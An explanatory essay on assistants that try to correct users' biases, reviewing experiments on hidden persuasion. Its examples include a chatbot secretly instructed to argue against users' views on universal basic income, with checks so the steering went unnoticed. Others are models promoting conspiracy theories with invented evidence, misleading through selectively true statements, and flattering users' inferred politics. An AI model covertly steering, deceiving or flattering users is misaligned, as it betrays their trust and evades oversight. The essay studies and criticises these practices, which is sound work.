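The researchers built a chatbot platform much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could bring along a file of their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

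- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people had the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, one conversation in which an AI plainly argued against their view of UBI.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to bring up UBI only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes. It could then add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation.

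Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because few Americans have firm views on it and partly because it fits into many everyday conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the first group had come across it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics about money. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60 percent of the first group.

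| Outcome, compared with people who had no persuasion | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in views on UBI (SDs) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Stronger feeling that the AI was trying to persuade (SDs) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Stronger feeling that the AI was biased (SDs) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

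The hidden arguments' effect of 0.034 SD only just reached statistical significance, and the 1-point shift on the monthly payment could easily be chance.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

According to Velez and colleagues, people have to receive a persuasive message and accept it, and the chatbot had trouble with both. It mentioned universal basic income (UBI) in only about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention.

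Even people who had received an argument for the assigned side barely changed their views. The researchers estimated the effect on them at 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest expected openings, but their views did not shift more. A passing remark is probably a weak argument. A typical hidden conversation contained about 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in an open one.

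Timing may exaggerate the contrast. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but some of the hidden remarks were weeks old by then. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make such a remark within a day of the survey, the hidden instruction's effect was 0.099 SD. The researchers canceled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

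Secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak result. In a pilot during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction had the chatbot argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, while others heard both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, five times the later effect of the UBI instruction. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and had nearly vanished by the final survey.

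A hidden instruction can work when the user is already discussing the subject at length. Tom's question about Mars gives his assistant little chance to discuss Apollo. If he asked about Apollo, the assistant would have his attention, but it could then give him the evidence openly.

UBI is also a matter of policy opinion, so neither the supporters nor the opponents the chatbot argued against were making a factual error. A brief remark might work better against a false belief if it contained a decisive fact. We also learn little about biases from the experiment. Hidden padding in Maya's schedule would change the date without persuading her of anything, so even if it worked the first time, she would still underestimate her next project.

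### What the users noticed

People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were somewhat more likely than other participants to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Both drops were small, at 0.11 SD, but about three times the size of the change in their opinions. They trusted the chatbot about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages, so a company might not see the effect in its usage figures for a while.

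The consent form had warned participants that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary customers. But the researchers also tried to avoid detection. A second AI model checked whether each mention of UBI seemed forced, and the software deleted a closing paragraph if it failed the check.

### Unrequested help and advice

Users may resent open correction, and psychologists call one form of this resentment reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes reactance as the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone is threatening, including the freedom to hold an opinion. The same paper lists concern about deception as a separate motive for resisting. Hidden steering may avoid reactance while it stays hidden, but a user who discovers it has grounds for both reactance and concern about deception.

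People sometimes respond to unwanted advice by doing the opposite. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), 130 students saw the taste ratings and calorie counts of four granola bars, one of which was plainly among the best. When a health magazine recommended that bar, 71 percent of students chose it, compared with 93 percent when the magazine strongly advised against it. Advice from a stranger at a shopping mall made no clear difference.

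In a second experiment, the magazine's warning had this effect only if students thought they might receive the bar they picked. Of these students, 95 percent chose the bar it had warned against, compared with 44 percent of students who expected a random one. The first group also felt very sure of their choice. In a third experiment, the reaction appeared mainly in people who scored high on a questionnaire about resenting rules and restrictions.

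The experiments used small groups of students making a trivial choice, and the magazine gave no reasons for advice that contradicted the figures in front of them. Maya's assistant could support its advice with her dates. Still, the experiments suggest that an assistant with a reputation for expertise could make her defend her figure of six weeks more firmly, especially if it just told her she was wrong.

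The wording of a correction also matters. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found more reactance when messages used language that threatened people's freedom (a correlation of 0.20). People who felt angrier or had more negative thoughts about a message tended to be less persuaded by it. An assistant is therefore safer saying "Your last twelve projects took half as long again as you estimated" than "You must allow nine weeks."

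Even welcome help can make people doubt their competence more if they didn't ask for it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, had 761 American workers imagine preparing a client presentation. Some imagined asking ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others imagined getting that help unasked. Unrequested help increased these doubts by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it came from ChatGPT and by much more when it came from a colleague, mainly because asking a colleague felt so unthreatening.

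Their second experiment, with 571 workers, bears on the consent view. An AI built into PowerPoint either waited for a request, offered help and asked whether to proceed, or drafted the slides without asking. Workers found the offer about as threatening as the finished draft, and both more threatening than help on request. Maya may therefore feel some of the same threat when an assistant asks permission to correct her as when it corrects her unasked. She might feel less if it asked when she first set it up, before she had an estimate to defend, though the experiment didn't test that. Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how much initiative an assistant takes with different kinds of task.

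Their participants only read about the help, and average feelings of threat were low throughout. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) studied real unrequested corrections of 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. After another user corrected them, these users shared content that was more partisan, more toxic and from less reliable sources. But those corrections came from strangers in public, whereas Tom's assistant would correct him in private, where he has no audience to save face for.

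### When the unrequested argument comes from an AI

People may be more open to an opposing argument when they think an AI wrote it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read an argument against their own position, for example a case against vaccination if they favored vaccines. Everyone on the same side read the same text, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI were more open to it, more willing to share it or look for further information, and less hostile toward the other side.

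Participants were more open to an AI's arguments because they thought it was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. An assistant that secretly steers its users would rely on that last belief while making it false. Tormala also cautions that the research did not consider whether the arguments were accurate, so the same openness could make misinformation more persuasive.

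An AI's advantage may lie mostly in getting people to listen to an argument rather than accept it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 points out of 100, and labeling the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference. With COVID-19 conspiracy theories, chatbots even did better when people took them for humans, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*.

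It can lose that advantage if people learn that someone with an agenda is behind it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Each then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them. The campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

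On seven-point scales, people felt their freedom was more threatened when the outreach aimed to persuade them, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom. Using a chatbot increased that feeling by only 0.19 and 0.27 points, but it made the outreach less acceptable by more than half a point in both countries, about as much as the aim to persuade did. People also thought worse of the organization responsible. Yet they were no less willing to take part when the campaign used a chatbot, so a company that only counted how many conversations it had would miss their disapproval.

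The chatbot damaged people's opinions of a campaign at least as much when the campaign only wanted to inform them. This casts doubt on the hope that a debiasing assistant will seem legitimate as long as it sticks to facts. However, participants were judging a political opponent's plans for an issue they cared about deeply. Maya chose her assistant and probably feels less strongly about her deadlines, so she might object far less to hearing about them.

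These findings can be reconciled with the debunking trials, in which telling people the AI's aim only slightly reduced its effect. People can disapprove of an attempt to persuade them and still find the evidence convincing. In *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) similarly found that people's most polarized views became less polarized after chatbots argued against them.

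### The moral case against hiding the purpose

A common test for hidden influence is whether those responsible could admit to it. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government must not choose a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. The same test can apply to a company with millions of users. The UBI chatbot's instruction would do badly on this test because its heading was "Private confidential goals".

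A sincere company might still pass the test by announcing that its assistant quietly works against users' biases and defending this by pointing to better decisions. A stricter version of the test requires that the practice still work after the announcement. Painted chevrons probably meet this requirement, because a road can feel faster even to a driver who knows why. Maya's hidden padding does not, because she would subtract it once she knew about it, unless she had asked for it in advance.

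*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans whose views on economic policy differed from most economists'. A strong warning that ChatGPT leaned toward the opposing party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. Most of the effect remained, so a company with good evidence has little need of secrecy. Any persuasion that does depend on secrecy works on people who would have resisted had they known more, and those people have reason to complain.

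Another objection is that hidden steering is manipulation. Sunstein has defined manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The padding fits this definition because Maya never gets to deliberate about it. The UBI chatbot fits less well because it gave people arguments they could think about as much as they liked. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is essentially hidden influence, a definition that covers both cases more easily.

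Thomas Mitchell's warning that even rational persuasion can mislead people applies here too. If a user thinks a chatbot is neutral, and over two months it mentions three advantages of UBI and no drawbacks, she may conclude that the drawbacks are minor.

The eight-week experiment weakens the usual defense of hidden steering, which is that it works on people who would refuse open correction. Comparing the average effect of the hidden arguments (0.034) directly with that of the debate (0.36) is unfair, because a company can't make its customers sit through a debate. But if about 9 percent of customers accepted an invitation to one and moved as much as the participants did, while the rest didn't move at all, the average effect would match that of the hidden arguments (0.034 / 0.36). On those assumptions, a company that could persuade one user in ten to hear the other side would gain nothing on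 average by hiding it.

A determined company might steer users more effectively than the researchers did, since they deliberately kept their instruction restrained and didn't train a model to persuade. The social media pilot suggests how much stronger hidden steering could be on subjects users raise themselves. The moral objection therefore shouldn't depend on the method being weak, and it becomes more serious as the method improves.

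Hidden steering has such small effects that someone might defend it as harmless, but its benefits are small too, and it loses the company some of its users' goodwill. The padding is easier to defend because it would improve Maya's dates whether or not she could be persuaded. The objection largely disappears if she has agreed to it; otherwise, the company has to explain why it didn't ask her.

### What the European Union's ban covers

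The EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, bans some manipulative uses of AI, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
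3. As a result, someone makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Openly telling Maya about her overruns does not meet the first condition. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also exclude lawful persuasion, which they associate with transparency and respect for autonomy. Hidden padding might meet the first three conditions, since it deceives her about how long the work should take and leads her to promise her client a later date. But a later date would rarely do her significant harm. Steering Tom toward the truth about Apollo would probably not meet the last two conditions, because he may never make a decision that depends on it.

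The ban therefore does not cover most well-meant hidden debiasing, the practice that most concerns critics who object on grounds of autonomy. It would be more likely to apply if the debiasing seriously harmed the user. Suppose an assistant decides that a user is too afraid of losses and hides the risks of an investment from her to correct for this. She invests her savings and loses them. The company's good intentions would not necessarily protect it, because the second condition covers effects as well as aims.

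Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Overconfidence and the planning fallacy are not on that list. Another part of the Act generally requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require them to disclose what the AI is meant to make people think. Participants in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study knew both that they were dealing with an AI and what it was meant to make them think.

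Enforcing the ban would depend on someone noticing the steering. Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors could do this, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political. A personalized assistant is harder to audit because it gives different people different answers for many legitimate reasons. An auditor would have to invent pairs of users who differ in a single belief or bias, ask the assistant the same question as each of them, and judge whether the users were told to expect the difference between the answers.

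## Who decides what counts as a bias

An auditor who finds that an assistant answered a user differently because it considered her biased still has to determine whether she was. Developers face the same question earlier, when they decide which beliefs and habits their assistant should treat as faults. Some errors are easy to establish, but others can't be established at all, and the word "bias" applies to fewer cases than it may seem to.

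### From missed deadlines to differences of value

Maya's case is the strongest because it is based on dates. People could disagree about when a project counts as finished or whether a client caused the delay, but if the assistant has misjudged her, she is in a good position to show it.

Tom's one false belief is a mistake. To find a bias, the assistant would have to look at how he treats evidence. If he trusts NASA's photo archive when a picture looks odd but dismisses it when a picture supports the Moon landings, he is applying two standards, which would be a bias even if his conclusion were true.

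Suppose a user is fairly sure that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about its origin. An assistant can tell her this and object if she claims to be certain, but it can't record her view as an error, because nobody has shown that it is one. She may have reached it through biased reasoning, but so may someone who is equally sure that the virus came from an animal market.

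A difference in values may not involve any error. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts whether climate change is occurring with whether someone favors carbon taxes. Suppose a user accepts the climate science but opposes a carbon tax because she thinks poor households today shouldn't pay for benefits to richer people later. Some philosophers hold that values can be true or false, but even they have no list of outcomes to check hers against. Calling her biased would mean little more than that the assistant's designers weigh these interests differently. If she also wrongly believed that the tax would double her heating bill, the assistant could correct that figure and leave the value judgment to her.

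An assistant should call something a bias, then, only if there is a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on its designers' opinions and the user has repeatedly erred in one direction. Maya's record meets both conditions, Tom's belief meets only the first, and the user who opposes the carbon tax meets neither. Developers have to sort every subject this way, whether or not they publish the result. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that rules for political answers require deciding which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion.

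### Whether to suspect conspiracy theories as a class

An assistant could avoid examining Tom's reasoning if it were entitled to distrust conspiracy theories in general. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is entitled to do so. In 2010, Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor called the two sides generalists and particularists. Generalists think one can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones, and particularists deny this.

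Particularists usually define a conspiracy theory as an explanation that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause of an event. By this definition, people believe a conspiracy theory if they think Guy Fawkes and others plotted to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, or if they blame al-Qaeda for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of these theories are plainly true, and Dentith (2023) argues in *Some Conspiracy Theories* that people should judge each one on its evidence, as they would any other theory.

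Quassim Cassam defends a general suspicion of conspiracy theories in *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, but he uses the term more narrowly, for theories that are speculative, contrary to received wisdom, convoluted and mostly the work of amateurs. They are also "self-sealing", meaning believers treat evidence against the theory as part of the plot. The exposure of Watergate doesn't fit this description, because the journalists had a well-placed source. Richard Popkin's book on the Kennedy assassination fits it, because Popkin, though an eminent historian of philosophy, had no inside source and no expertise in forensic pathology or ballistics. Cassam thinks this is enough to make Popkin's theory suspect before anyone looks at the details.

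Cassam adds that weighing the evidence can miss what a theory is for. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a 1903 forgery about a supposed Jewish plan for world domination, served to incite violence against Jews. Anyone who considers it on its merits mistakes propaganda for an attempt to explain something. He regards even moon-landing theories as political in a broad sense, since they blame a hidden part of the state.

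According to Dentith, criticisms like these apply to some conspiracy theories, perhaps many, and are best used as guidelines for examining a particular one. M. Giulia Napolitano has proposed that conspiracy theories are beliefs held in a way that insulates them from all counterevidence. Dentith answers that if even one believer would change his mind given new evidence, not every belief in a conspiracy is insulated in this way. The debunking trials found many believers who changed their minds. An assistant should therefore find out whether Tom's belief is insulated from counterevidence rather than assume it is.

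Some of the dispute is about words. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup argue that each side's view, as usually stated, is right under its own definition of "conspiracy theory", though they think a substantive disagreement can be revived. Cassam himself considers the two positions compatible, because a person can be suspicious of a theory and still examine it.

The choice between particularism and generalism mostly affects how an assistant responds before it has examined anything. Suppose a nurse says her hospital is hiding its infection figures. A particularist assistant would ask what she has seen, while a generalist one would start by doubting her and might note that she is prone to conspiracy thinking. Cassam's criteria wouldn't count against her, since she is in a good position to know, but software that reacted to the word "hiding" could easily overlook that.

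Particularism also takes less work for an assistant than for a person. People have limited time, so they have a reason to dismiss some theories by type. An assistant can look up the evidence on a particular theory in seconds, and the evidence on Apollo and the *Protocols* has been available for decades. Dismissing theories by type would save the assistant little time and would sometimes be unfair to a user like the nurse.

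A generalist could reply that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, so Tom's view of Apollo does reveal something about him. That is some evidence, but research Cassam cites on American conspiracy theories shows its limits. Liberals tended to believe that President Bush ordered the September 11 attacks, and conservatives that President Obama was born abroad. A general readiness to see plots doesn't explain why someone accepts one of these theories and rejects the other. Tom's user model could record as fact that he believes the moon landing was staged, but labeling him "conspiracy-minded" would be a guess.

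### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

The debunking trials showed that AI can move people away from false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it can move people toward them as effectively. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. They allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

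The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, the figures were 11.9 and 12.9 points. The safeguards made almost no difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was told to.

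Debunking a theory was more likely than promoting it to change people's beliefs by a large amount, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Debunking persuaded some people to give up a theory almost entirely, whereas promotion more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

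People couldn't tell from the quality of the conversation whether the AI was promoting a belief or debunking it. They rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking AI), learned more new information from it, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. The researchers then told the participants who had talked to the promoting AI that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Those participants' belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level.

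In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. In the promoting conversations, 5.9 percent of claims were false, compared with 22.8 percent in the second experiment. In about 15 percent of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing the facts and ended up arguing against it. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, so they label its results exploratory.

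The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models available at the time. Companies have released newer ones since.

| Model told to promote the theory | Average change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it did so | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

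GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it. The other three models readily promoted theories, and when told to debunk them, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 most of the leading companies had not done so.

The fourth experiment also showed a second advantage for the truth. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised that proportion by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately come to suspect.

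### Why a changed mind is weak evidence of a correction

Suppose a company reports that its assistant lowered users' confidence in some belief by 12 points on average. In the first two experiments, an AI produced changes of about that size whether it argued for a false theory or against one. The drop is therefore almost no evidence of whether the assistant or the users were right.

A very large change in belief is slightly better evidence that the user has moved towards the truth. If half of an assistant's conversations argued for the truth and half against it, and people responded as in the first experiment, then 16 / (16 + 7), or about 70 percent, of the changes of 40 points or more would be towards the truth. If only one conversation in five argued for the truth, this would fall to (0.2 × 16) / (0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 7), or about 36 percent. So we need to know how often the assistant is right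 before we can treat its success in changing a user's mind as strong evidence that the user was wrong.

The users' approval isn't a reliable test either, since they preferred the AI that misled them. Someone has to check the claims against something other than the user's reaction. Maya's case can be checked against the finishing date, and Apollo against the rock samples, the reflectors and other evidence that outsiders can examine. The carbon tax has no comparable check, and a company that counted how many users changed their minds would learn only that its assistant was persuasive. Such counts also can't meet Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof, which requires evidence that people benefit.

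Checking each claim separately isn't enough. Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three experiments. Promotion still raised belief in all three, by 5 points under the accuracy instruction and by about 11 without it. The AI could mislead with true statements, which is called paltering, by picking out suspicious facts, leaving out their context or placing two facts side by side so that they implied something false. An assistant could truthfully tell Tom that NASA erased some of its original Apollo 11 tapes and that the Cold War gave the United States a motive to win the space race. If it stopped there, he would be more mistaken than before, even though both statements are true.

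### The assistant's political lean

An assistant's designers may separate facts from values carefully and still build in their own leanings. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, without telling them which model had written each answer. The table gives average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and the more liberal side of each issue.

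| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models leaned liberal by default, although the direction varied by issue. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in role-played conversations, where seven of eight models leaned left and Grok's slight lean to the right could have been chance. Approval of a position doesn't measure its accuracy, but an assistant that leans liberal may also be quicker to flag bias in a conservative user. Nobody seems to have tested this.

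The models' political lean also changes with the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose from the default only to between 85 and 93 percent. An assistant with a user model may already know the user's politics, so it might flatter a conservative user more than it corrects them.

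Timoneda's experiment came closer to ordinary chats than multiple-choice surveys do. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk and then asked six AI systems about subjects including abortion, climate change and Nazism. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position 35 percent of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, though it didn't simply agree with the conservatives. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user much the same answer.

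Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. The newer one had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. If what an assistant counted as bias changed in the same way between versions, Maya's record would still be about dates, but a user with strong political opinions could find the assistant treating a view as biased that it had considered reasonable a month earlier.

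### The provider's interests and its reach

A company may profit from some of its users' errors. OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026, and by the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Many advertisers profit from users who give too much weight to immediate pleasures. A company might also be tempted to classify distrust of AI companies as a bias.

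OpenAI's current policies limit the first danger. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI selects ads based on the topic of the current conversation and does not use past chats or memories. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that, according to the company, ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and safeguards help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. But OpenAI sets these rules itself and could change them once its records of users became more valuable.

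The same announcement put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. If one user in a hundred received the same mistaken correction, 12 million people would be pushed in the same direction. Human advisers make mistakes too, but the mistakes of a thousand teachers with different leanings partly cancel out. When errors are independent, the average error of n advisers shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. An error that one model gives all its users doesn't average out.

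### How a record of weaknesses could be misused

To help Maya, her assistant needs a record that she underestimates the time her projects take by a third. A client who saw that record could exploit her by offering a fixed fee with a heavy penalty for lateness, confident that she would accept. The record could reach someone else through a data breach, a sale of the company that runs the assistant, or a partner who knows her password.

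Tailoring arguments to individuals has made them little more persuasive in trials so far, but a manipulator can also use an assistant's records of its users to choose targets. Costello and colleagues estimated how far AI could move different people by comparing their beliefs after AI promoted a claim with their beliefs after AI debunked it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent users were harder to move. An assistant that remembers years of conversation could probably tell which users trust it.

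Users have some defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to recommend sponsored products. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect of the instructions in every model, except where the sponsored product was harmful. This is encouraging for people who suspect a sponsor, but few would think to add such a request when they believe they are getting help with their biases.

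### Safeguards

Outside audits are the most developed of the proposed safeguards. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes one that Princeton researchers carried out just before the November midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states and put the same political questions to each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, blind to the memory setting, rated the slant of each answer. Each user served as their own comparison, so the researchers didn't need to invent pairs of users.

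With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of the 576 answers to people who had asked for voting advice gave it outright, so the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but the audit shows that outsiders can detect a slight, unannounced effect of personalization in a commercial product, as they would have to do with hidden debiasing. They would need willing users and would have to repeat the audit, since Timoneda found that a system's treatment of different users can change while its average position stays the same. An audit for slant also can't establish which of two answers was correct.

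A second proposal is to let users see and edit their user models. Maya could then add that her clients kept changing the brief, and Tom could delete "conspiracy-minded". No published trial appears to have tested whether such control makes corrections more accurate or exploitation harder. The bias blind spot gives some reason for doubt, since people may delete the entries they most need. Maya, for example, might remove her overruns after a bad week. An assistant could reduce this risk by letting her dispute an entry and keep both her version and the original, as long as she could still delete the entry.

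Editing also changes only what the company has stored. In Timoneda's experiment, the systems inferred users' politics from a few remarks in the same conversation, and the Princeton researchers note that a model often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The assistant could therefore draw the same conclusion again after a user edits the profile.

Accuracy constraints have the best evidence, because Costello and colleagues tested one directly and found that it weakened promotion far more than debunking. But these constraints work only if the company wants them, and an AI can still mislead people with true statements. A stricter rule would cover the overall impression an answer leaves as well as each statement in it. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis already goes some way toward this, but judging an overall impression is harder than checking a fact such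 as a date, and auditors would have to make the same judgment.

Accuracy alone can't determine the answer to a question of value. Stray and colleagues propose a different standard for such questions, maximum equal approval. They start with the answers that can't be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less, then choose the one with the smallest gap in approval, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average ratings. In their study, an answer with one short paragraph for each side came closest to this standard on 60 percent of the issues. Readers' approval of this answer was, on average, less than 10 percent lower than their approval of one that took their side. The drop was much larger in some cases, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion.

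This standard would work well for the user who opposes a carbon tax but badly for Tom. An answer designed to please both people who believe in the moon landing and people who don't would devote a paragraph to the claim that it was a hoax. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only issues that depend on values. A company can't do this because its users ask about everything, so it must decide which standard applies before using either. It could at least publish a list of the claims its assistant treats as settled, with the evidence for each, so that outsiders could challenge an entry before the assistant used it to correct anyone.
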